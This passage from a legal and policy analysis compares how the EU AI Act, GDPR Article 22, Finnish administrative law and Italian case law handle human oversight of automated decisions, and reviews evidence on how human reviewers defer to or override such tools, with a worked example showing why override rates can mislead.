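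On this account, the wording of Article 22 calls for a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 calls for someone with the training and authority to intervene in the system or stop it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-organised overseer may protect people better than a person who merely has to click "approve". This is convincing for errors that affect many people, but less so for the loan applicant with the mistyped birth date, who needs somebody to open her file.

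Baum and Laux distinguish people who can intervene before a decision takes effect from those who review logs afterwards and can only improve later decisions. A recruiter who checks rejections every Friday helps that week's applicants only if the company holds the rejection letters until she has finished.

The contrast between the two laws is less sharp in practice than in their wording. The Working Party and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required much more than a human's presence under Article 22. Article 14 also requires human approval in one case, since nobody may act on a face match until two people have confirmed it. Its mention of automation bias refers particularly to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, so its drafters seem to have expected that the person who decides would often also oversee the system. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's terms,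 and they accept that one person can hold both roles.

Baum and Laux warn about having the same person use a system and oversee it. A store recruiter who has to fill ten posts by Monday needs the ranking, so she is badly placed to report that it is faulty. They suggest having a second, independent person review overall patterns. At the supermarket chain, an analyst at head office could compare the applicants whom each store rejected. Baum and Laux also suggest that the system show the recruiter where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

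### From the software company to the supermarket

The software company that makes the hiring tool is the provider. It designs the screen, the override function and the stop function, identifies the measures it leaves to customers, and writes the instructions for use. The supermarket chain is the deployer. It appoints and trains the overseer, follows the instructions, and makes sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants about the tool. Before using the tool on its own employees, for example for promotions, it must inform them and their representatives. The recruiter who oversees the tool has no duty under either article, only the tasks her employer gives her.

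A duty can go unmet when each company knows only part of what good oversight requires. The software company may know that its tool underrates people with career breaks, but not that the chain has two recruiters for thousands of applications. Suppose its instructions ask for "a trained recruiter" to check low-ranked applicants, and the chain gives a trained recruiter 400 of them a day. The provider identified a measure and the deployer carried it out, but neither worked out how many files a person can check. An inspector would probably blame the chain, which knew the workload and owed the recruiter the necessary support. But the provider should have considered the context of use, and a maximum number of files per day in the instructions would have solved the problem.

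The division no longer holds if the chain adapts a general-purpose chatbot to sort applications. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that creates an AI agent for such a purpose can become a provider. An organisation also becomes a provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system. The chain would then have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26, and design oversight for a model it did not build.

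Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, or risk a fine. These duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The chain could then be responsible for explaining the tool's weaknesses to its recruiters without having any right to learn them from the supplier.

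Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a bare exclusion of high-risk uses in the terms of service does not count if the supplier's marketing or examples promote those uses. The chatbot is then high-risk itself, and its supplier is the provider from the start. The draft does not settle what "clearly specified" means for the duty to help, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

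### Almost superhuman attention

Article 14 describes a person who understands a complex system, notices when it behaves oddly, resists its suggestions, reads its output correctly and knows when to stop it. Critics object that this takes almost superhuman abilities. People tire, and few of those assigned the job could follow how a modern model reaches its output. Baum and Laux add, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the ironies of automation, that people who only supervise a process often have a harder task than those who carry it out, and less practice at it.

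The article requires the provider to enable people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not oblige the recruiter to succeed. If she misses an error because the tool flooded her with alerts, the provider is responsible for the design and the employer for the workload. The article also refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a team can share the required abilities. Proportionality reduces the demands further. A day's delay does little harm in recruitment, so nobody has to watch the hiring tool continuously, whereas software that controls a machine may need someone who can react within seconds.

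This answers the charge that the Act requires too much of individuals, but it does not show that oversight will work. Article 14 relies on people to deal with risks that the provider could not remove in other ways. If they cannot, applicants bear those risks regardless of which company is liable. Proportionality could also become an excuse for minimal oversight. A provider could test oversight by inserting errors into a day's rankings and counting how many the overseers find. If trained people with enough time still miss most of them, the provider should not rely on oversight to control that risk.

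### The unfinished standard

Providers could get more precise instructions from a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such reference for the AI Act concerns quality management under Article 17. Following that standard creates no presumption of compliance with Article 14.

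The German standards body DIN published a public draft of the standard on oversight on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The drafters had planned to cover oversight in one document with logging and transparency. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) still referred to that plan in December 2025, when it issued its own guide in the absence of a standard. International standards bodies have also drafted general guidance, listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

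The table of contents that DIN published for the European draft distinguishes review after the event, intervention when the system raises an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover the time available to react, cases in which no human could intervene in real time, and overload. Others limit the risk that a provider may leave for the deployer to handle, and cover testing for automation bias, which would go further than the awareness that Article 14 mentions. For face matches, the draft includes mechanisms to keep the two reviewers independent and technical means to block results that nobody has reviewed.

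Decisions about overload or tolerable risk are partly political, and the public has limited access to the process. The German edition of the draft costs at least €105.20. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

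The Commission was also late with its own guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They were due by 2 February 2026, but it released a draft only in May and took comments until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). These guidelines are not binding and cover only classification. Guidance on the requirements themselves is to follow. The 2026 amendments require that guidance to cover Article 26 as well, so the Commission could use it to explain what support an overseer needs.

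### The new dates and the tools they spare

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original schedule would have raised costs without justification.

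This argument is stronger for providers than for deployers. A software company that designs an override function now may have to redesign it when the standard appears. A supermarket chain can train a recruiter and let her suspend a tool without a European standard, although it needs the provider's instructions to know what to train her for. Until December 2027, applicants have to rely on existing law, including Article 22 of the GDPR.

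For regulated products, the Commission can also limit Article 14 where the law for that sector already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify such cases. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign a competent overseer to a high-risk medical device.

Many older systems will be exempt from both articles after the new dates. The Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system's market date is the date on which the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool in 2029 without meeting Article 14, and its customers will not have to appoint an overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change,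 but private employers have no such deadline. Because a significant change ends the exemption, a provider that learns recruiters are misreading its scores may have a reason not to fix the screen.

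## Finland's automated administrative decisions without a case handler

The EU AI Act will require organisations to assign a competent person to oversee a high-risk system, but that person need not look at every case. Since May 2023, Finnish law has let public authorities issue a decision that no person has seen if the case needs no individual judgment and the authority has made particular people responsible for the system. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, grants child benefit this way.

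No human is in the loop when the software decides, but people write its rules beforehand, take over the cases it cannot handle, check samples of its decisions and deal with complaints. Italy's highest administrative court, by contrast, held in 2019 that an algorithm may not be the only basis of an administrative decision.

### Why Finland needed a law

Under section 118 of the Finnish constitution, civil servants are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone whose rights an official has violated can demand that the official be punished and can claim damages. This works for an ordinary benefit decision because a caseworker made it. When software refuses a benefit, no official has acted in that case. The applicant might blame the programmer, the head of department or the clerk who entered a wrong date in a register, but the constitution does not specify which of them is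 responsible.

Finnish authorities had automated many decisions before the legal questions about automation were resolved. Hallintovaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, the report of parliament's Administration Committee on the reform, lists the objections. In 2018 and 2019 the Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, repeatedly told the government that the general laws on administration did not resolve several problems with automation, including the accountability of officials. The deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the chancellor of justice, who both supervise public authorities, found that the tax authority and Kela lacked the legal basis for their automated procedures.

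The GDPR did not fill the gap, because its exception for decisions authorised by national law applies only if a country has such a law. The Constitutional Law Committee also considered the GDPR insufficient by itself, because the regulation's purpose is to protect personal data, not to secure good administration or legal remedies.

The Finnish government reports that parliament passed the reform on 23 February 2023 (Valtioneuvosto 2023). It took effect on 1 May, and authorities had 18 months to make existing systems comply with it.

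### What the statutes require

The rules on individual decisions are in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Finlex publishes in English translation as *Administrative law* (2003). Under section 53e, an authority may automate a matter that requires no case-by-case consideration. If parts of a matter do require it, the authority may still automate the final decision once an official has assessed those parts. For example, an official could decide that illness excuses a student's poor results, and software could then calculate the payments and send the letter. In lending, the software usually acts first and a person afterwards.

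The software must follow processing rules, which section 2 of the Information Management Act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The Finnish Parliament's Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) noted that this in practice excludes AI systems that learn. Authorities may still use AI to help an official who makes the final decision.

Section 53f also allows an authority to automate a decision about an individual only if that person can demand, free of charge, that the same authority, or another under the same data controller, reconsider the whole decision. This condition does not apply if the software grants the person's request and nobody else has an interest in the matter. Under section 53e, a person, not software, must decide the request for reconsideration. The committee stressed that section 53f does not itself create a right to reconsideration. If no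 other law provides for it, the authority may not automate refusals of individuals' requests.

Section 53g requires the authority to tell the person that software resolved the matter and where to read the authority's decision to use the software.

Chapter 6a of the Information Management Act sets out what the organisation must do. Parliament added the chapter through *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023).

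| Section | Duty |
|---|---|
| 28a | Record who is responsible for each task, and document the processing rules well enough to demonstrate that they are lawful |
| 28b | Check before launch and at every change that the system matches the documentation, and name a person responsible for this |
| 28c | Monitor the decisions after launch and correct errors without delay, and name a person responsible for this |
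| 28d | Make a formal deployment decision that gives reasons and identifies the decision-maker |
| 28e | Publish the deployment decision and inform the public about the automation |
| 28f | Use suitable technical measures to keep the data current and correct |
| 28g | Employees who carry out these tasks have the criminal liability of civil servants, except that they cannot lose their post as a penalty |

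The documentation must show how the system avoids discrimination, how it investigates a case and hears the person concerned, and how it gives reasons. Someone must approve each document after checking that its content is lawful. For at least five years, the authority must also be able to show which rules were used to decide a particular case and at which stages a person took part.

Section 28g closes a gap in liability for staff who work for a public body under an ordinary employment contract. It does not mention the employees of an outside software company, so a contractor's programmer could write a faulty rule into the code without bearing the same liability as the official who approved it.

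### A child benefit claim

Parents in Finland usually apply for child benefit before the birth. According to Kela's deployment decision for this benefit, *Lapsilisän automaattinen myöntöpäätös* (2024), a mother fills in the form on Kela's website. When the population register agency reports the birth, the software grants the benefit and sends her a written decision by post or online. The facts are simple enough that Austria also pays its family allowance automatically at birth, as Zußner (2026) notes in *Austria*.

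Kela's staff wrote the processing rules in advance, including the limits beyond which a case always goes to a person. They tested the system against those rules, and language specialists checked the wording of the letters. Pirkko Kilpeläinen, the head of the development unit, then approved the system, which started on 29 October 2024.

The automated procedure covers only online applications, so a caseworker would have decided the mother's claim if she had applied on paper. Other claims go to a caseworker when they meet one of the limits in the processing rules. The published decision does not list these limits, so a parent who waits longer than others cannot tell from it why her claim went to a caseworker.

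After launch, Kela monitors quality mainly by having staff examine a random sample of automated decisions. These samples detect common errors much better than rare ones. If a faulty rule makes one decision in 20 wrong, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly include several wrong decisions. If it makes one in 1,000 wrong, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including any.

A mother who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal to the Social Security Appeal Board and then to the Insurance Court. Neither is part of Kela, although section 53f requires reconsideration within the authority or under the same controller. Kela's *APT vaikutustenarviointi* (2022), a reply to a questionnaire from the drafters of the law, describes this internal step. All of Kela's benefits have a procedure called self-correction or something similar, in which Kela first reconsiders a challenged decision.

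Jobseekers have a less direct way to get a person to review an automated decision. The KEHA Centre, a state agency that supports the employment services, automates the statements that unemployment benefit payers rely on. According to KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), nobody can appeal against such a statement. A jobseeker can ask the employment authority to review it or appeal against the later decision on her benefit. Both options still provide human intervention, but she may have to deal with two organisations to correct one error.

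The official who reconsiders a case has the ordinary duties of Finnish administration, such as investigating the matter adequately and giving reasons. Unlike Colorado's legislature, Finland's therefore did not have to define "meaningful" review. It also set no minimum time per case and no rule against deferring to the first result.

### When silence decides a case

Granting child benefit is the easy case for this law because the parent gets what she asked for, but Kela also uses software to end benefits. Kela's *Yleisen asumistuen automaattipäätökset, kun asiakkaat eivät ole toimittaneet asumistuen vuositarkistushakemusta määräaikaan mennessä* (2024) covers housing allowance recipients who do not return their annual review form. Kela writes to recipients about two months before the review to warn them that the allowance will end if the form does not arrive. If Kela has not received it five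 days before the payment date, the software ends the allowance.

Kela reasons that this involves no judgment, since a form has either arrived or not, but deciding what to do about a missing form can require judgment. If a tenant is 84, has returned the form on time for ten years and is now in hospital, a caseworker who noticed the missing form might ring her before stopping the payment. The software has no rule for such a case unless somebody anticipated it.

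The same difficulty arises with students. Kela asks those who have made too little progress for an explanation. If a student answers that she was ill, a person would have to use judgment to decide her case. If she does not answer, her case no longer requires discretion, and the software cancels her aid. This is fair to students who ignore the letter, but less fair to those who did not reply because they were ill.

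Other authorities leave more unfavourable decisions to people. At the National Land Survey of Finland, an officer takes over if the decision would be negative or more information is needed, according to its *Automated decision-making*. Finnish Customs does not automate penalties, and if it does not accept a declaration, an official normally hears the customer and decides. The statute permits both this practice and Kela's because it limits automation by whether a decision requires discretion, not by whether it causes harm.

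Discretion is hard to delimit. According to KEHA Centre's summary, the government's bill describes two kinds of matter that software may resolve. In the first, the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts. In the second, the law leaves much room for interpretation, but the authority has an established practice of always resolving cases with certain features in the same way.

The second category, established practice, is much more contestable. It consists of discretionary decisions that officials have made in the past. If they have treated 500 similar cases alike, automating the 501st makes equal treatment more certain. But the software checks only the features in its rules, whereas a caseworker could notice that the 501st case differs in a way nobody had considered relevant. Practice may also stop developing once software applies it, because officials no longer see the ordinary cases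 that might have changed their minds.

KEHA has one sensible safeguard against this. If a jobseeker chooses to make a statement in her own words when she has the opportunity to be heard, it goes to an official, though this again helps only those who write.

The law also distinguishes automated decisions from assistance. According to PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, a decision is not automated if the system drafts it and an officer checks and finalises it. Chapter 8b covers only decisions that no natural person has reviewed and approved. An authority could therefore use a learning AI system for a discretionary matter if an officer approved each draft, and the chapter does not specify how closely the officer must check it. After the SCHUFA judgment, if officers almost always accept the system's drafts, those drafts might still count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR,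 but the Finnish safeguards would not necessarily apply to them.

### The Italian rule against exclusive reliance

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, developed its position in disputes over the education ministry's use of software to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers complained that the software had sent them to distant provinces without regard to their stated preferences, and nobody could explain the result to them.

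In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019 the court took a view close to the later Finnish law. It welcomed automation for standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion. It treated the software's rule as a general administrative rule that people make and the machine only applies, and accepted that the machine might apply it alone. Officials had to exercise any discretion when they designed the system. The ministry lost because neither the teachers nor the judges could understand how the software had allocated the posts. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, cites the court's observation that such systems require technical, computing and statistical skills as well as legal ones. The court gave this as a reason to require an explanation that translates the formula into the legal rule behind it.

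Judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019 added the rule against relying exclusively on automation. The decision process must include a human contribution that can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The judges used the English term "human in the loop" for this model.

The court relied partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, from which it derived a general principle that significant decisions should not rest on automation alone. It was also concerned with accountability. Because a statute gives a power to a particular public body, the final decision must be attributable to that body, which must be able to verify that the algorithm's result is logical and lawful. Given these guarantees, the court saw no reason to confine algorithms to matters without discretion. The Italian legislature later wrote the requirement of a human contribution into the 2023 public procurement code.

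The Finnish parliament and the Italian court began with the same concern about accountability. The parliament kept software out of discretionary decisions but let it make other decisions without a case handler. The court allowed software in both kinds of decision, provided that a person can reject the result.

The Italian rule would add little to a child benefit claim. An official would compare a birth notice with a form that the software had already matched, and after a few hundred identical files she would probably stop looking. The rule would help more with the housing allowance, because an official who saw the file before the payment stopped could phone the tenant in hospital. However, the court required a contribution "capable of" refuting the result, which leaves open whether an official must look at each file. If a person only has to be able to step in after a complaint, the Italian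 rule comes close to Finnish reconsideration.

Italy is stricter about openness than Finland. The Italian court wanted people to be able to learn how an algorithm decides, including its priorities and the data it uses. Finnish authorities must publish the deployment decision and the grounds for using automation, but chapter 6a does not require them to publish the processing rules.

### Who answers for a faulty rule

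The strongest argument for the Finnish model is that the responsible people have a real decision to make. Kilpeläinen could have refused to approve the child benefit system. She had an impact assessment and quality control plans, and she did not have to decide 300 cases that day. An official who answers for one well-documented choice is easier to hold to account than a clerk whose signature is on thousands of decisions she never considered.

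Austria's Constitutional Court accepted a similar idea in 1980. As Zußner explains, it held that a computer may issue decisions if each can be traced to the will of the responsible official, who might, for example, approve the program in advance.

Some legal scholars suspect that the accountable official will nevertheless become a legal fiction. Kilpeläinen also approved the system that ends housing allowances and, according to Kela (2025), another that ended students' housing allowance after a change in the law. She cannot know how each system treats every claimant, and is not legally expected to. One person may have written the rule, another checked its lawfulness, a third tested the software and a fourth monitored it. If a wrong rule goes unnoticed, each may be able to show that they did their own task carefully. Criminal liability requires at least negligence, so perhaps nobody would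 be guilty.

A caseworker who makes an honest mistake usually goes unpunished too, so this objection does not distinguish the two systems as sharply as it seems to. But her mistake harms one family, while a faulty rule harms every family it applies to. Finnish records show which rules decided each case, so the authority can find everyone a faulty rule affected, which would be very difficult after a caseworker's misunderstanding. The wording of section 50 of the Administrative Procedure Act permits the authority to correct those decisions but does not oblige it to.

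Somebody has to discover an error before it can be corrected. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who studied all the statements submitted during the drafting of the law, criticise the reform for neglecting the perspective of ordinary citizens. According to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, they think digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers. The sampling figures support this view, since a rare error is more likely to come to light through a complaint than through a check of 200 files. The people best placed to report an error may be ill, old or unsure of their rights, and they have 30 days to request reconsideration where the general procedure applies.

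Kela and the KEHA Centre both state that nobody may appeal against a decision to deploy an automated system. A tenant who believes that ending an allowance always requires judgment has to wait until she loses hers and then raise the point in her own appeal. The ombudsman and the chancellor of justice can examine a whole system, as they did before the reform. But the authority makes the first judgment on whether its cases need discretion, and it saves staff time if it concludes that they do not. A second authority could review that judgment before launch, at least for systems that refuse or end benefits.

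## How reviewers behave in experiments and agency records

Most laws on automated decisions rely on a human reviewer and assume that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong, though Finnish law does without one in routine cases. Some public bodies know how often their staff depart from a tool, but their records rarely show whether the staff or the tool was right. Researchers can tell in experiments because they know which outputs are wrong, but the conditions are artificial.

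### Catalan prisons and Polish job centres

Prisons in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending or attacking somebody inside. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter 10 or 43 risk factors, and the program returns a low, medium or high risk. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people work with the tool, and about 100 of them are validators who check whether the rating fits the data. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said that the validators reach the same result as the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". That implies an override rate of 5% or less, though this is his estimate and not a published count.

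An official report from 2014 suggests that reviewers had many ratings they could have questioned. RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended, but also to 43% of those who did not. Since few prisoners reoffend, more than four in five of those with such a rating did not. A validator could not necessarily have caught these as mistakes, because a medium rating is not a prediction that someone will reoffend, and no one can tell for certain from a file who will. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool for years, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal, however, argues that automation bias has led professionals using RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of violence against women, to disregard their own judgment.

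The validators' figure also covers only existing ratings. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. At the time, 5,785 of them had no valid risk assessment, because nobody had done one or it had expired after six months.

Poland's override rate was even lower. From 2014 to 2019, software in the country's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get, but clerks had the final say. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks changed just under 1% of results in early statistics and below 4% in later counts. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They had to give reasons only if they disagreed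 with the software.

Clerks who accepted the software's results did not necessarily agree with them. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless for their daily work. Some clerks also influenced the results through the data they entered. For example, a clerk had to choose one of 22 answers to record a person's main obstacle to finding work, and the choice could change the person's score. If she picked an answer that put the person in the group she wanted, she was counted in the statistics as agreeing with the software, although she had made the decision herself.

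In the United States, some reviewers override far more often. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews evidence on judges who see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. In several places, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release people, so more defendants stayed in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But Green also cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

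### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with the kind of people who will have to oversee hiring and lending software under the EU AI Act. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs.

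The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood for their performance at work. They had also received a sum of money that tripled and decided how much of it to pay back, which stood for repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from software that did not use gender or nationality, which the researchers called the fair AI. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

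Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking its advice.

The AI still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italian applicants. These reviewers rejected the software's clear recommendations almost half the time, about nine times the Catalan validators' highest rate, but its bias still affected their choices. One likely reason is that their disagreements with the AI did not consistently favour any group, while its influence always favoured the same groups.

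The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the claim that oversight is not enough better than the claim that it may perpetuate discrimination, because no group had the generic AI decide alone. The AI would have chosen its preferred applicant every time, so the professionals probably reduced the effect of its preference for men considerably, though they also lost much of its accuracy.

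In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer. If the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out. Few of the laws discussed so far would give them that guidance or feedback.

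### Harsh marks, résumés and reoffending

Other experiments have found much more deference. *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary by the software company OwnYourAI of a résumé-screening study with 528 participants, reports that people almost perfectly reproduced the racial bias of the AI that advised them. The Commission's professionals knew about the bias in their software and could see how it had graded each characteristic. If the résumé screeners had no such warning, that might explain part of the difference.

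In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI. The experts could then revise it. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they were significantly more likely to accept a score that was too harsh if they believed it came from an AI. As in the Polish job centres, people accepted results from a system they said they did not trust.

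This is worrying for anyone who asks for a review of a refusal, since a wrong refusal is also a harsh error. Hiding the source of the score might help, but a reviewer who does not know it came from software cannot look for the mistakes software typically makes.

Some results are more encouraging. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Their participants were crowd workers, students and practitioners in fields such as criminology and social work, and professionals who use the real tool. They predicted whether a released prisoner would be back in prison for a new crime within two years, with or without the algorithm's help. According to the 2022 preprint, the help systematically made their predictions more accurate. One of the researchers, Antonio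 Andrés Pueyo, had helped create RisCanvi, so he had an interest in the result. The finding also compares people with the tool to people without it, so it does not show whether they would have done better by copying the tool's answer.

Human review may well make a strong tool's output worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Better AI models produced better work, but this advantage disappeared after human review because reviewers often edited the strong models' output back towards the average. Fuqua's newsletter is a second-hand source, but the mechanism is plausible, since better software leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

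Earlier research, which Green reviews, focused on people who trusted automation too much. Later experiments found that people also reject accurate advice, and that they are generally bad at telling which advice to reject. The Commission's experiment and the grading experiment show both errors, since reviewers followed the AI too little in one and too much in the other. A law that warns only against automation bias does not address the rejection of accurate advice.

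### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the decision-maker's discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

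None of the seven documents defined "meaningful", but Green found three elements common to them all. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand the algorithm, and must consider all the relevant information. California's privacy regulations have since defined human involvement by almost the same three elements, so his objections apply to them too.

American judges already have the authority to disagree with an algorithm's recommendation, and they often use it badly. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers understand an algorithm, but they can make people trust it more even when its recommendation is wrong. In one experiment Green cites, explanations raised people's trust in the recommendations even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. People also find it hard to consider everything once they have seen a score. In simulated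 cases, judges and law students gave more weight to the risk of reoffending, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk assessment.

Green's second objection is political. Suppose a city wants to buy a tool that many residents distrust because it makes mistakes. Officials promise that a human reviewer will always make the final decision. This calms the critics and the city buys the tool, but the reviewer cannot reliably correct its mistakes. When the tool harms somebody, the officials can blame the reviewer.

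Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the people who sold and bought such a system were chiefly responsible, although he accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough.

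Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. There is no reason to use a score that only supports sentences judges would have imposed anyway, but a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some sentences, and the court could not justify those on the same grounds.

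For the same reason, he rejects frequent overrides as a sign of quality. If an agency trusts a tool so little that it expects staff to override it often, it should improve the tool or stop using it. He wants a public body to justify its choice of an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

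### How far the replies go

The simplest reply is that laboratory tasks imitate the work poorly. Recruiters do not hire people to add up numbers, and some of the Commission's participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice. A more specific problem is that the researchers gave the software only the information that the professionals could see, which made the comparison clean but removed the main advantage of a human reviewer. The Austrian job centre advisers interviewed every client and were supposed to learn things that were not in the software's data. An experiment without such interviews can hardly show how much they help.

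This reply does not apply to all of Green's evidence. The American judges were deciding real cases and knew things about the defendant that the score left out. London police officers on real operations judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Another reply is that reviewers fail because of their working conditions, which an organisation can change, rather than the limits of the human mind. The Polish case supports this, since clerks cited a lack of time and a fear of supervisors. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same job centres, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the tool. The American insurer whose staff reportedly had to match an algorithm's predicted discharge dates is an extreme example of an organisation constraining its reviewers.

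Some remedies have better evidence than others. Green cites findings that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system, so training alone probably achieves little. Having the reviewer form her own view before she sees the output is more promising. More time seems necessary, but does not ensure that she will use it well. The grading experts, for example, had a piece of work and a wrong score in front of them and could have corrected the score.

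Giving reviewers more time also costs money. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that a company with enough reviewers to stand behind every decision as their own would not need the software. This fits a process that leaves a doctor 1.2 seconds per claim, but it is too strong where checking is quicker than deciding, or where a person and a tool together are more accurate than the person alone.

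Green objects to using a human reviewer to justify a doubtful tool, but he does not want the software to decide alone. A defender of oversight can accept this objection and still want a reviewer, provided that somebody has measured what the reviewer contributes.

### One override rate, very different reviewers

Suppose a tool approves or denies 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers A and B each check all 10,000 decisions. Both catch 40% of the errors, but A also overrides 2% of the correct decisions, while B overrides only 0.2%. A third reviewer accepts every decision the tool makes.

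| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 500 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Correct results wrongly changed, out of 9,500 | 190 | 19 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Errors left | 490 | 319 | 500 |

A's 10,000 reviews reduced the number of errors by ten, although she is the most independent of the three as measured by override rate. If each review takes five minutes, she worked more than 800 hours, or about 83 hours for each error she removed on balance. B worked the same number of hours and removed 181 errors, at less than five hours each.

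The override rate counts both the errors a reviewer corrects and the errors she introduces. If a tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, an override rate of 3.9% means 390 changed results. That would leave 110 errors if every override were a correction and 890 if every one were a mistake. When a case has only two possible answers, a reviewer improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are right. That share is 51% for A and 91% for B.

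A reviewer with a low override rate can also have a large influence. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) showed on a standard data set that a reviewer can change the overall results significantly even if she may depart from only a limited share of the recommendations. The effect depends on whose cases she changes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants come from one district, and all of A's 190 wrong changes are refusals of people from there, she has wrongly refused 19% of them. Her override rate would be the same if those 190 changes were spread across all districts.

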